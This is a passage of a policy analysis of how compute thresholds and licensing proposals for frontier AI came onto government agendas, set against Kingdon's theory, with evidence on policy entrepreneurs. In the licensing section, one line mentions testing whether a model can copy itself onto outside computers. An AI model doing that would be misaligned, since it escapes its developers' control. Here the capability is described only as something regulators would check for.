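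The thresholds also correspond to rough training costs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated these in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). He assumed that a developer rents H100 chips at $2 an hour and runs each at 40 per cent of its top speed, or 8 × 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. Clark added 50 per cent for bugs and failed runs, which brought the cost to about $104 million for the American threshold of 10^26 operations and $10.4 million for the EU's threshold of 10^25.

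### How a measurement became a proposal

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, published "AI and Compute". They estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Later researchers, with more data, found that it grew more slowly but still very fast, roughly quadrupling each year. Amodei and Hernandez supplied what Kingdon calls an indicator, but they did not propose a legal threshold.

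Compute became a more useful indicator when researchers found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the compute used to train a model and its loss, or prediction error. More compute lowers the loss, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Without this finding, a regulator could have learned little from compute beyond how much a developer had spent.

Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to treat compute as something governments could act on. In March 2018 Tim Hwang argued that analyses of AI's effects on society had neglected the chips it runs on. In 2020 Miles Brundage and colleagues discussed how measuring compute might let companies, and even states, verify one another's commitments. In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard, described how such verification might work. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training, developers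 would keep records of the run, and inspectors would check that the two matched. His paper was about how to enforce rules on large training runs, whatever those rules were.

Proposals for a threshold followed within months. Pistillo and colleagues list several of them:

- On 22 May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested a threshold of capability, "or resources like compute", as a starting point for governing superintelligence.
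- On 25 May Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today" for deciding which models to regulate.
- In July Gillian Hadfield and colleagues called for a national registry of large AI models.
- Also in July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, named compute as one possible way to define models that could be dangerous enough to regulate.
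- On 20 October Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out computing power should have to identify their largest customers, as banks do.

The softening up was brief by Kingdon's standards. Specialists had spent five years on the measurement but only about five months publicly discussing a legal threshold before Biden signed his order. Heim and Koessler published the fullest defence of the idea in May 2024. By then the order was in force and the EU had agreed on its text, so their paper could not have caused either law. They complained that there was little academic literature on thresholds even though regulators increasingly relied on them.

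One reason for the speed may be that regulators already knew how to use a simple number to decide where to look more closely. Heim and Koessler point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then studies the risk in detail. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

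### The two numbers

Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. A separate reporting duty for data centres was based on speed rather than total operations, and applied to clusters of chips capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take just under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

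The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26, and it is unclear who proposed it. Heim and Koessler write that the thresholds were meant for future models, and as of July 2024 no company had officially reported a model above 10^26. The thresholds were also provisional. They applied only until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions, which the Secretary then had to update regularly.

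Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold covered models already on the market, probably including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. It is unclear who proposed 10^25. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that later updates are meant to keep singling out the most advanced models, but it doesn't explain where the number came from.

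Heim and Koessler explain the difference between the American and European thresholds by noting that regulators can set a threshold above the current frontier, at it or below it. The Americans set theirs above it to learn about the next generation of models while companies were developing it. The Europeans set theirs at the frontier, accepting that duties would apply to products people were already using.

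CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) says that the order's threshold became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were working on their own rules for advanced models at about the same time. It is still the reference point for most American state bills. This looks like spillover in Kingdon's sense, as legislators reused a device that another government had already adopted. The laws now compare as follows, with the state provisions as CSIS describes them:

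| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and the results of safety tests to the government | Issued 30 October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, ensure cybersecurity | Adopted 13 June 2024; duties apply from 2 August 2025 |
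| California S.B. 53 | More than 10^26 operations, and developer's revenue at least $500 million in the previous year | Publish a safety framework, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report incidents, normally within 15 days | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California in the final version | Publish a safety framework, assess and reduce severe risks, report incidents within 72 hours | Signed December 2025, then amended |

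California's legislature had passed an earlier bill with the same 10^26 threshold, S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, explained the number to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He said the threshold was "a clear way to exclude" many models that evidence showed could not cause critical harm. He also said that models already released had been tested for highly hazardous capabilities and would not be covered. His reason fits the order's aim of reaching the next generation of models, but it does not show why the order's drafters picked 10^26.

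It is unclear how much of this counts as research uptake. The May and July 2023 proposals came early enough to influence the order. Egan and Heim's paper came out only ten days before the order, yet the order included a similar idea, requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. The drafters may have seen the idea before the paper was published, or they and Egan and Heim may have taken it from someone else.

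### Why specialists preferred compute

Compute thresholds did well on Kingdon's criterion of technical feasibility. Developers know in advance how much compute a large run will use, because they have to reserve chips and money for it. The EU's drafters relied on this when they required developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that they will. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the Act's explanation that training "takes considerable planning", including the allocation of compute. The rule is also easy to draft, and Article 51 states it in one sentence, with a number and a unit that engineers already use.

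The alternatives to training compute were harder to put into practice. A test of dangerous capabilities would measure risk more closely, but a regulator can run it properly only on a model that already exists, and specialists disagree about which tests to use. A threshold based on the number of users could not be applied before release, when that number is unknown. "Effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, would require someone to measure those improvements. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), legal frameworks use training compute despite its faults mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance.

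A high threshold met the criterion of value acceptability because it regulated the largest developers without burdening universities and small companies, which is what specialists working on advanced AI in 2023 mostly wanted. OpenAI and Microsoft, which would have had to comply, publicly supported the idea or something close to it. Pistillo and colleagues list only supporters, however, so their list doesn't establish how common the view was. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face agreed that the metric had emerged in good faith, but by 2024 he thought it was already starting to become obsolete.

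The cost to government looked tolerable because a threshold filters out nearly all models, so officials could study a handful of companies and leave thousands of others alone. Clark warned that governments would still need expensive staff who could interpret the test results. He also predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it expected, because many developers had already spent over $10 million on a training run.

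Public acquiescence is hard to judge because these sources contain no polling on thresholds. Officials, researchers and companies did most of the arguing, as Perry and Uuk had expected for AI safety standards. Opponents tried to widen the debate beyond these groups. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz complained about limits on "how much math you're allowed to do" and asked what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model above the threshold. His version of the rule was easier to understand than the actual rule, although neither the order nor S.B. 1047 would have forbidden such a model.

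Politicians had reason to be receptive to compute thresholds, particularly in the United States, where the threshold was above every existing model and so did not disrupt any product that voters or businesses relied on. In Europe, CSIS reports that member states' representatives were reluctant from the outset to impose duties on developers of frontier models. Limiting the strictest duties to a small top tier probably made agreement easier, though CSIS does not report a negotiator saying so.

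These qualities are easy to find in an idea after governments have adopted it. The comparison with other metrics is better evidence, since capability tests and user numbers also had supporters but were less feasible. But the criteria cannot explain why the US and the EU chose thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Almost nobody thinks compute measures danger well. Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, call it a "very crude proxy". Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. For example, Pistillo and colleagues report that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic tests, and that performance then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Compute alone would not have shown when to expect that rise. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such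 as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's non-profit research division, went further in July 2024. She wrote that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as a proxy for risk, and that the thresholds governments had designed would probably fail to reduce that risk.

Supporters reply that a threshold is only a first filter. In Heim and Koessler's scheme, a developer whose model crosses it must notify the regulator and examine the model, and the results determine the developer's further duties. The cruder the metric, the lighter the duties should be. The American order fits this scheme well because it mostly required reports. The EU AI Act is more demanding because it also requires developers to reduce risks. But a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic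 risk despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP, and Heim and Koessler think the Act's codes of practice can match safety measures to evaluation results.

This is a good reply when the filter catches a harmless model, because the developer only does some extra paperwork, but it is less convincing when the filter misses a dangerous model, which then never reaches the second stage. In the EU, the Commission can partly correct such mistakes by designating a model below 10^25 on other grounds, such as its number of users. A draft of California's S.B. 53 included a weaker power, which would have let the attorney general propose extending the law to smaller developers, subject to new legislation, but legislators removed the provision.

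The biological threshold has less evidence behind it than the general one. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether it made sense at all. Scaling laws are less firmly established for specialised biological tools than for language models, and data quality may matter more. These tools also need about a hundred times less compute, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many more developers.

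### What happens as the technology changes

Better algorithms let developers get the same capabilities from less compute. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that for image classification and language models, these improvements have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If that rate held, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 in October 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold.

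Falling prices cause the opposite problem. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost of 10^26 operations would fall by more than 60 per cent over the same three years. More companies could then cross the threshold, including ones well behind the frontier. A fixed threshold can therefore miss models as dangerous as those it was meant to catch, while also covering companies that are not among the largest developers.

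The usual way to keep a compute threshold current is an updating clause. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to revise its conditions regularly, and the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. But Heim and Koessler acknowledge that it is not obvious whether an update should raise or lower the threshold. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, while evidence that models above it are safe, or many small companies crossing it, would be a reason to raise it. Officials who update the threshold will have to decide what they most want it to cover.

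OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, raised a different difficulty. The company had trained it to work through a problem at length before answering, and it did better with more time. That extra time uses inference compute, the operations a model performs while people are using it, which training thresholds do not count. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that inference now contributes about as much to the capabilities of frontier models as training does. They point to o1-mini, a much smaller model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen outside S.B. 1047.

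The same change makes training compute harder to define. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text and then improve it with further training. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the first stage, since the later stages usually added around 1 per cent and repeated measurement would be impractical. The AI Act's explanatory text counts every stage, including the computation used to produce artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025 industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 per cent of the total and expected the share to grow. The choice of which stages to count barely mattered in 2024, but it could now determine whether a model near the threshold is covered.

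Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions that legislators would have to answer. If a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all of its use count as training? What if a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold? Different states could give different answers, and developers would have an incentive to choose whichever counting method kept them under the threshold.

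The threshold still has some use despite these criticisms. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the most powerful models of the next few years are likely to exceed today's thresholds, and that nobody has devised a better trigger based on the properties of models. A rule triggered by dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, accepted in 2024 that thresholds did not capture exactly what their supporters wanted, but considered this a poor argument for doing nothing.

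### From models to companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan's own solution is entity-based regulation, in which legal duties depend on the characteristics of the company rather than those of a particular model. They think frontier AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators approve medicines one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. With banks, regulators supervise the company, because its products change constantly and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

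As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. Such a law could address dangers that are not properties of any one model, such as a developer letting a foreign government steal an important algorithm or failing to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A model-based law also has to define when a modified model is new enough that its developer must report again, whereas an entity-based law could require reports at regular intervals and before major decisions.

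Companies might try to avoid the trigger by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice in an industry with so few large developers. They admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that, if dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models, a law aimed at the biggest spenders would miss many of the people who could do harm. Their dollar figure is also no better grounded in evidence of danger than the 10^26 compute threshold, but legislators can understand it and it should need less frequent revision.

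Legislators had already begun to add financial tests. The first version of S.B. 1047 used compute alone, but the version that passed also required the training compute to have cost more than $100 million. New York's RAISE Act had a similar test before it adopted California's test of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, which a Massachusetts bill also uses. A Michigan bill uses only spending. It requires the developer to have spent over $5 million on computation for the model in question and over $100 million on all its models in the previous twelve months. CSIS thinks the low $5 million figure was probably a response to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only about $6 million.

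The California and New York laws use hybrid triggers, so a developer faces the full set of duties only if it trains a large enough model and earns enough revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan had discussed hybrid triggers two months before California's governor signed S.B. 53, but this does not show that they influenced it, especially since they preferred to measure spending. A laboratory that spends billions of its investors' money before it sells anything would meet their spending test but not California's revenue test. The revenue condition also does not address the danger of small models, which the governor had cited when he vetoed S.B. 1047.

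The legal thresholds have hardly changed. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. The main American state laws use 10^26, and no binding federal threshold had replaced the order's by the middle of the year. The set of models above these thresholds has changed more. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and three above 10^26 (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4). These are outside estimates, and companies often keep the compute of their newest models secret, so the real count is probably higher. If training runs keep growing, every serious developer will pass 10^26, and the revenue test will then decide who has to comply in California and New York.

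## Licensing of AI models: widely proposed, rarely enacted

In 2023 executives, researchers and senators proposed that developers should need government approval before training or releasing a frontier model. As of early December 2026, no American or European law required this, though a developer whose model crosses a compute threshold takes on other legal duties.

### How a licence would work

Licensing is a form of approval regulation, in which a company may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has examined experimental evidence that it is safe. *Certified Safe* (2024) uses this definition and works out a detailed scheme for AI. Under a licence, the company must show that its product meets the standard, and the product stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive. In ordinary enforcement, the regulator must instead show that the company broke a rule,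 often after the product has gone on sale.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. Deployment licences are closer to what other industries have, but the paper suggests they might not be enough for AI, because someone could steal a model before its release and developers use unreleased models internally. A development licence could require a risk assessment before each training run and protection against theft.

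*Certified Safe* combines the two. It adapts the procedure that the US Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify new types of aircraft:

1. **Before training**, a developer planning a run above a compute threshold applies for authorisation. It submits the model's details, a timetable and a forecast of how the model's capabilities will develop. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures.
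2. **During training**, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists what the model must satisfy before release, and the developer plans experiments to test each requirement.
3. **After training**, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. **If the model passes**, the regulator issues a document that sets the conditions of release and the safety duties that continue afterwards.

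One such experiment might test whether a model can copy itself onto outside computers, an example that Sam Altman gave the Senate.

The regulator would also need a rule for turning test results into decisions. Anderljung and colleagues sketched one with four levels of risk. A chatbot that can answer schoolchildren's questions about biology would face no extra restrictions. If tests found no severe risk but left much uncertainty, the developer might release the model under close monitoring for a year or so. A model that could help design vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would evade them, would need strong safeguards, such as checking users' identities. The developer should not release a model that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture without human help.

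### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants

American drug approval grew out of a disaster. In 1937 S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a common drug for throat infections after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress had favoured a drug safety law for some time, according to *Certified Safe*, and in 1938 it passed one that required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. This fits Kingdon's account, in which a focusing event opens a window for an idea already in circulation.

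At first, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to reject a drug and could not check whether it worked. Congress strengthened the law in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States.

In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would classify algorithms by their complexity and potential for harm, and keep the most dangerous off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective. Other advocates of licensing have pointed to nuclear power, where a company needs a licence from a specialist commission before it can build a plant. As precedents for licensing the development of AI models, Anderljung and colleagues cite the special certificates that experimental aircraft need even for test flights, and the federal programme that registers and inspects laboratories holding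 dangerous pathogens.

These comparisons show that prior permission is normal for dangerous technology, but they make the regulator's task look easier than it would be for AI. A drug maker names the disease it wants to treat, so the FDA knows what to test. Aviation regulators have learned from decades of crashes. A general-purpose model has no single use, and the catastrophes that licensing is supposed to prevent have not happened, so nobody can check the tests against them.

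### Licensing reaches the agenda

On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee questioned Altman, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Senator Josh Hawley said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the technology had not yet entered public consciousness.

Altman recommended a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain capability level and could revoke licences. He also wanted specific safety tests and independent audits. Marcus wanted a review like the FDA's before a company releases a product to 100 million people. The company would have to argue that the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would examine its case. Montgomery opposed a new agency and asked for rules on particular uses of AI, but she conceded that some tools might need a licence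 when Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her.

The law firm Pillsbury lists senators from both parties as supporters of a federal AI agency, including Graham, a Republican, and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker. But Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for such a vast technology. Altman answered that the scheme was for artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broadly human-level abilities, and not for what models could do at the time. He said such systems might take a long time. This made licensing sound less burdensome, but also less urgent. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping new rules.

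More proposals followed. Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft published a blueprint that recommended licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. In July Anderljung and colleagues presented licensing as the strictest of several options, after voluntary standards and penalties for breaking mandatory ones. They thought it was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches seemed inadequate, and warned that it could be excessive for existing systems. In August the AI Now Institute and two other advocacy groups, which were more concerned with consumers and competition, proposed requiring developers to demonstrate compliance before and after release (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, *AI Governance at the Frontier*, 2025).

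Senators Richard Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the subcommittee, announced a framework for legislation on 8 September, according to Inside Privacy. The first of its five parts was a licensing regime run by an independent body, which could audit companies that applied for licences, as Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* explains. Companies would need a licence for "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g., GPT-4)" or for models used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition, as quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). The other parts covered liability for harm, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

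Altman had talked about licensing future systems, whereas the senators named a model that OpenAI was already selling and also included a technology that police forces used every day. Somebody could easily support one scheme and oppose the other. The broad support for licensing in 2023 therefore came partly from people using the same word for different policies.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year. A year later, the entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* in AGORA, a database of AI policies, still listed the framework as proposed. Licensing had reached the governmental agenda, but nobody had assembled a majority for a specific text, a task Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer assign to political entrepreneurs.

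### What governments enacted

President Biden's order of October 2023 did not require permission for large training runs, partly for legal reasons. Biden could demand information under the existing Defense Production Act, but a new licensing agency needed an act of Congress.

The Trump administration briefly came closer to requiring prior approval in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then said that the White House was considering an order under which such models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". According to CSIS, the order issued in June only created a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access. On 12 June the government also used export controls to block non-US citizens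 from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. These controls did not create a general duty to seek approval before release.

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require companies to get permission before releasing a model, and neither does the EU AI Act. The European Commission can, however, make a company restrict or withdraw a model after its release.

China has gone further with its interim measures on generative AI, which have been in force since August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Under the measures this is a filing, but officials test services before accepting them, so in practice it works much like a deployment licence. It does not cover training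 or models used only internally, and much of the assessment concerns political content. China's example weakens the claim that no government could run an approval system for AI, although it is easier to check whether a chatbot produces forbidden political statements than whether it could help someone build a weapon.

### How licensing scored on Kingdon's criteria

Licensing did worst on technical feasibility because specialists had not agreed on a test of safety. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that evaluation methods were immature, and thought that testing whether a model reliably does what its developer intends might be harder than testing for dangerous capabilities. *Certified Safe* lists writing a complete set of requirements and designing a reliable experiment for each among the main difficulties. Narayanan and colleagues later compared five governance proposals, including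 *Frontier AI Regulation* and California's S.B. 1047, and found no consensus on which techniques best reduce the risks. Without a test it trusts, a regulator would have to refuse nearly all models or approve them on weak evidence.

Supporters can reply that the FDA also began with crude powers and improved. *Certified Safe* recommends that governments start work early on evaluations and release requirements to make approval possible later. This is a good argument for preparation, but it implies that licensing was not ready in 2023. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* made the same criticism of Altman's proposal in the week of the hearing.

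The proposal also lacked an agency able to judge applications. At the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself, and Altman said that he loved his current job. Many of the people who could judge a frontier model worked for the companies that would be applying. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a regulator without enough expertise could come to depend on those companies, and urged governments to recruit specialists. Recruiting them would take money and time, so licensing also did worse than a reporting rule on **tolerable cost**.

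Specialists disagreed about the **value acceptability** of licensing. Some objected that it would protect established companies, which can most easily afford the tests and lawyers. Supporters answered that a high threshold would exempt small developers, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller organisations that had to comply. But a threshold would not exempt the company most likely to challenge OpenAI or Google, a well-funded newcomer training a very large model. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents and wrote that its designers should actively counter this.

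Licensing would be especially hard on open models, whose developers publish the weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download. Revoking a licence achieves little once thousands of people have copies, so a cautious regulator would demand much stronger evidence before approving an open release, or refuse it. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, accepted this and argued that companies should not be able to share the most capable models freely. Supporters of open models could fairly see licensing as a ban on the most powerful open models. A less strict version would restrict only models that tests found dangerous, but this again depends on good tests.

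Licensing also raised a constitutional question in the United States. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* pointed out that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech, and that it was unclear how a licensing requirement would fit with this. The problem seems greatest for open models, since putting weights online is more like publishing, compared with selling access to a chatbot.

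A lack of public support was probably not the obstacle to licensing. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52 per cent of Americans supported FDA-style approval of certain AI systems, and a later April survey that found 70 per cent support. Respondents answered before opponents had made much of a case, so their support may have been shallow.

Many politicians were receptive to licensing in May 2023, but Congress is slow. Durbin told the hearing that the Senate was created to slow things down and not to react to public sentiment. A mass poisoning had helped overcome legislators' hesitation in 1938, but nothing comparable happened with AI in 2023. The best-known supporters also said that licensing was meant mainly for systems more dangerous than those already on the market, so a senator who believed them had little reason to fight for it that year. As with Clinton's health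 reform, officials were interested before specialists had settled on a version that many people could support.

### What survived

CSIS compared nine frameworks for governing frontier AI, including six American state bills, the EU's code of practice and voluntary commitments by companies. All nine require developers to write a safety plan, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of their models, and take measures to reduce those risks. Many also require developers to report serious incidents. A licensing agency would have wanted much the same information from applicants, but these frameworks don't require an official to approve it before the model is released.

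Other parts of the package were less successful. Illinois made the independent audits Altman proposed compulsory, but legislators removed them from the California and New York bills before these became law. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement.

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Department license the outside organisations that assess AI developers, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Unlike earlier licensing proposals in Congress, the bill would not require developers themselves to hold a licence. An earlier draft would have required developers to disclose the risks they had assessed before releasing a new model, according to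 *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), but it did not require an official to approve the release.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This reverses the burden of proof in a licence, because development continues unless the government finds a danger. A draft bill from Anthropic would make it harder for the government to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge, and could do so only for a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

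A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is stricter than licensing: it would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Congress had passed none of these bills by 1 December. Trahan was then rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The changes listed in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) would add to the act's reporting and audit duties without requiring prior approval.

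## Who connected proposals to problems: researchers, companies and legislators

In Kingdon's theory, a proposal makes no progress unless someone connects it to a problem and a political opportunity. Think tank researchers, elected legislators and AI companies have all done this in AI policy, and the companies often campaign for or against rules that they would have to follow. Advocacy alone cannot explain why compute thresholds became law and licensing mostly did not, because both had prominent advocates in 2023.

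### What policy entrepreneurs do

Michael Mintrom and Phillipa Norman reviewed the research on policy entrepreneurs in 2009 and singled out four activities: reading the political situation well, defining problems, building teams and leading by example. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, advises entrepreneurs to tell a good story, have a solution ready, and adapt to the kind of window that opens. Together, the two lists describe a rough sequence of work, although the steps overlap in practice.

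An entrepreneur first has to get officials to see the problem in a way that makes the proposal look like an answer. Sending them more evidence can backfire, because they ignore most of what they receive. According to Cairney, officials start asking for evidence once they have accepted a particular view of the problem. Tobacco campaigners had excellent evidence that smoking kills, but they also talked about the harm to children, calculated the economic costs, and set a right to clean air against the right to smoke.

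The entrepreneur then needs allies, preferably with a range of goals. The organisations that sponsored California's S.B. 1047 included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which worries about human extinction, and Encode Justice, a youth group with wider concerns about AI.

Showing that the idea works on a small scale also helps, because officials then take less risk in adopting it. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments for its own models. Two years later, California required developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks.

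Advocates can also choose where to make their case. One who gets nowhere in Congress can try a federal agency, a state legislature or Brussels. Kingdon compared entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave. Cairney points out that Kingdon was describing the American federal government, where no single person can do much to bring the wave on. In smaller political systems, especially on subjects that attract little attention or money, an entrepreneur can be more like Poseidon, moving the streams himself. Entrepreneurs there also have more opportunity to import a finished solution from elsewhere instead of spending years softening people up. American state bills that reuse the federal threshold of 10^26 operations fit this description, although California is a large political system and its AI bills attracted plenty of attention.

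Finally, the entrepreneur waits for a policy window, which Cairney prefers to compare to a space launch that controllers will abort unless every condition is right. Entrepreneurs cannot control all of these conditions, but they can decide which proposals to develop and have them ready when a window opens.

### Do policy entrepreneurs change outcomes?

Most of the evidence on policy entrepreneurs comes from case studies, which usually start with a policy change that happened. Researchers who look for a persistent advocate behind every successful law will generally find one. They may also find equally persistent advocates behind proposals that failed, which fewer people study.

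Arnold (2021), in *Does Entrepreneurship Work?*, avoided this problem by comparing many places. Between 2008 and 2012, hundreds of towns and other local jurisdictions in New York State passed measures to ban or restrict fracking, a method of extracting gas by breaking up rock with high-pressure fluid. Some of these places had a policy entrepreneur, a local campaigner who devoted much time and energy to the cause. Using a survey of municipalities and an archive of their decisions, Arnold found that places with an entrepreneur were significantly more likely to adopt a measure.

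Arnold's *Understanding Local Fracking Regulation*, a summary of the same research, adds that places with more advocacy adopted more measures. Advocates did better when they understood local government and knew the subject. Under some conditions, they also showed signs of using "salami tactics", which means seeking a large change in small steps. Perry and Uuk's suggestion that an advisory body might come before stricter AI rules is a version of this.

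These findings are better evidence than a collection of success stories, but campaigners may have been more active in towns where residents already disliked fracking. A town board is also a small political system, where Cairney would expect one determined person to matter most. The findings are much weaker evidence on whether one person can influence the US Congress or the European Union.

### An experiment with state legislators

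An experiment can address the problem of campaigners choosing receptive places. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran one on AI policy, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, inviting each to a webinar on AI for state legislators that December.

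The researchers randomly assigned each office one of six emails. These combined three approaches with two ways of framing AI:

- Some emails told a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error.
- Some gave neutral, factual information about AI, with fact sheets.
- The control emails gave basic background on the think tank and a link to its website.

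One framing emphasised technological competition and the other ethics. The researchers then recorded whether each office clicked a link to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

Engagement was 28 per cent higher with expert information than with the control email, and 34 per cent higher with a story. Schiff and Schiff treat the two approaches as equally effective, so the difference is not a reason to replace fact sheets with anecdotes. It is surprising that stories were as effective as expert information on a subject as technical as AI, where governments have worked hard to get more expertise.

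The ethical framing worked as well as the economic one, and Schiff and Schiff report that this was true regardless of party. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more. Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more, which is a problem for anyone who wants to inform legislators by email, because the legislatures with the fewest sources of information were less likely to respond.

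The percentages are relative, so the number of extra responses a story produced depends on how many offices responded to the control email. If the researchers divided the emails evenly, each approach reached about 2,400 offices. If 10 per cent responded to the control email, that would be about 240 offices, and a story would have drawn about 80 more. If 1 per cent responded, a story would have drawn about 8 more.

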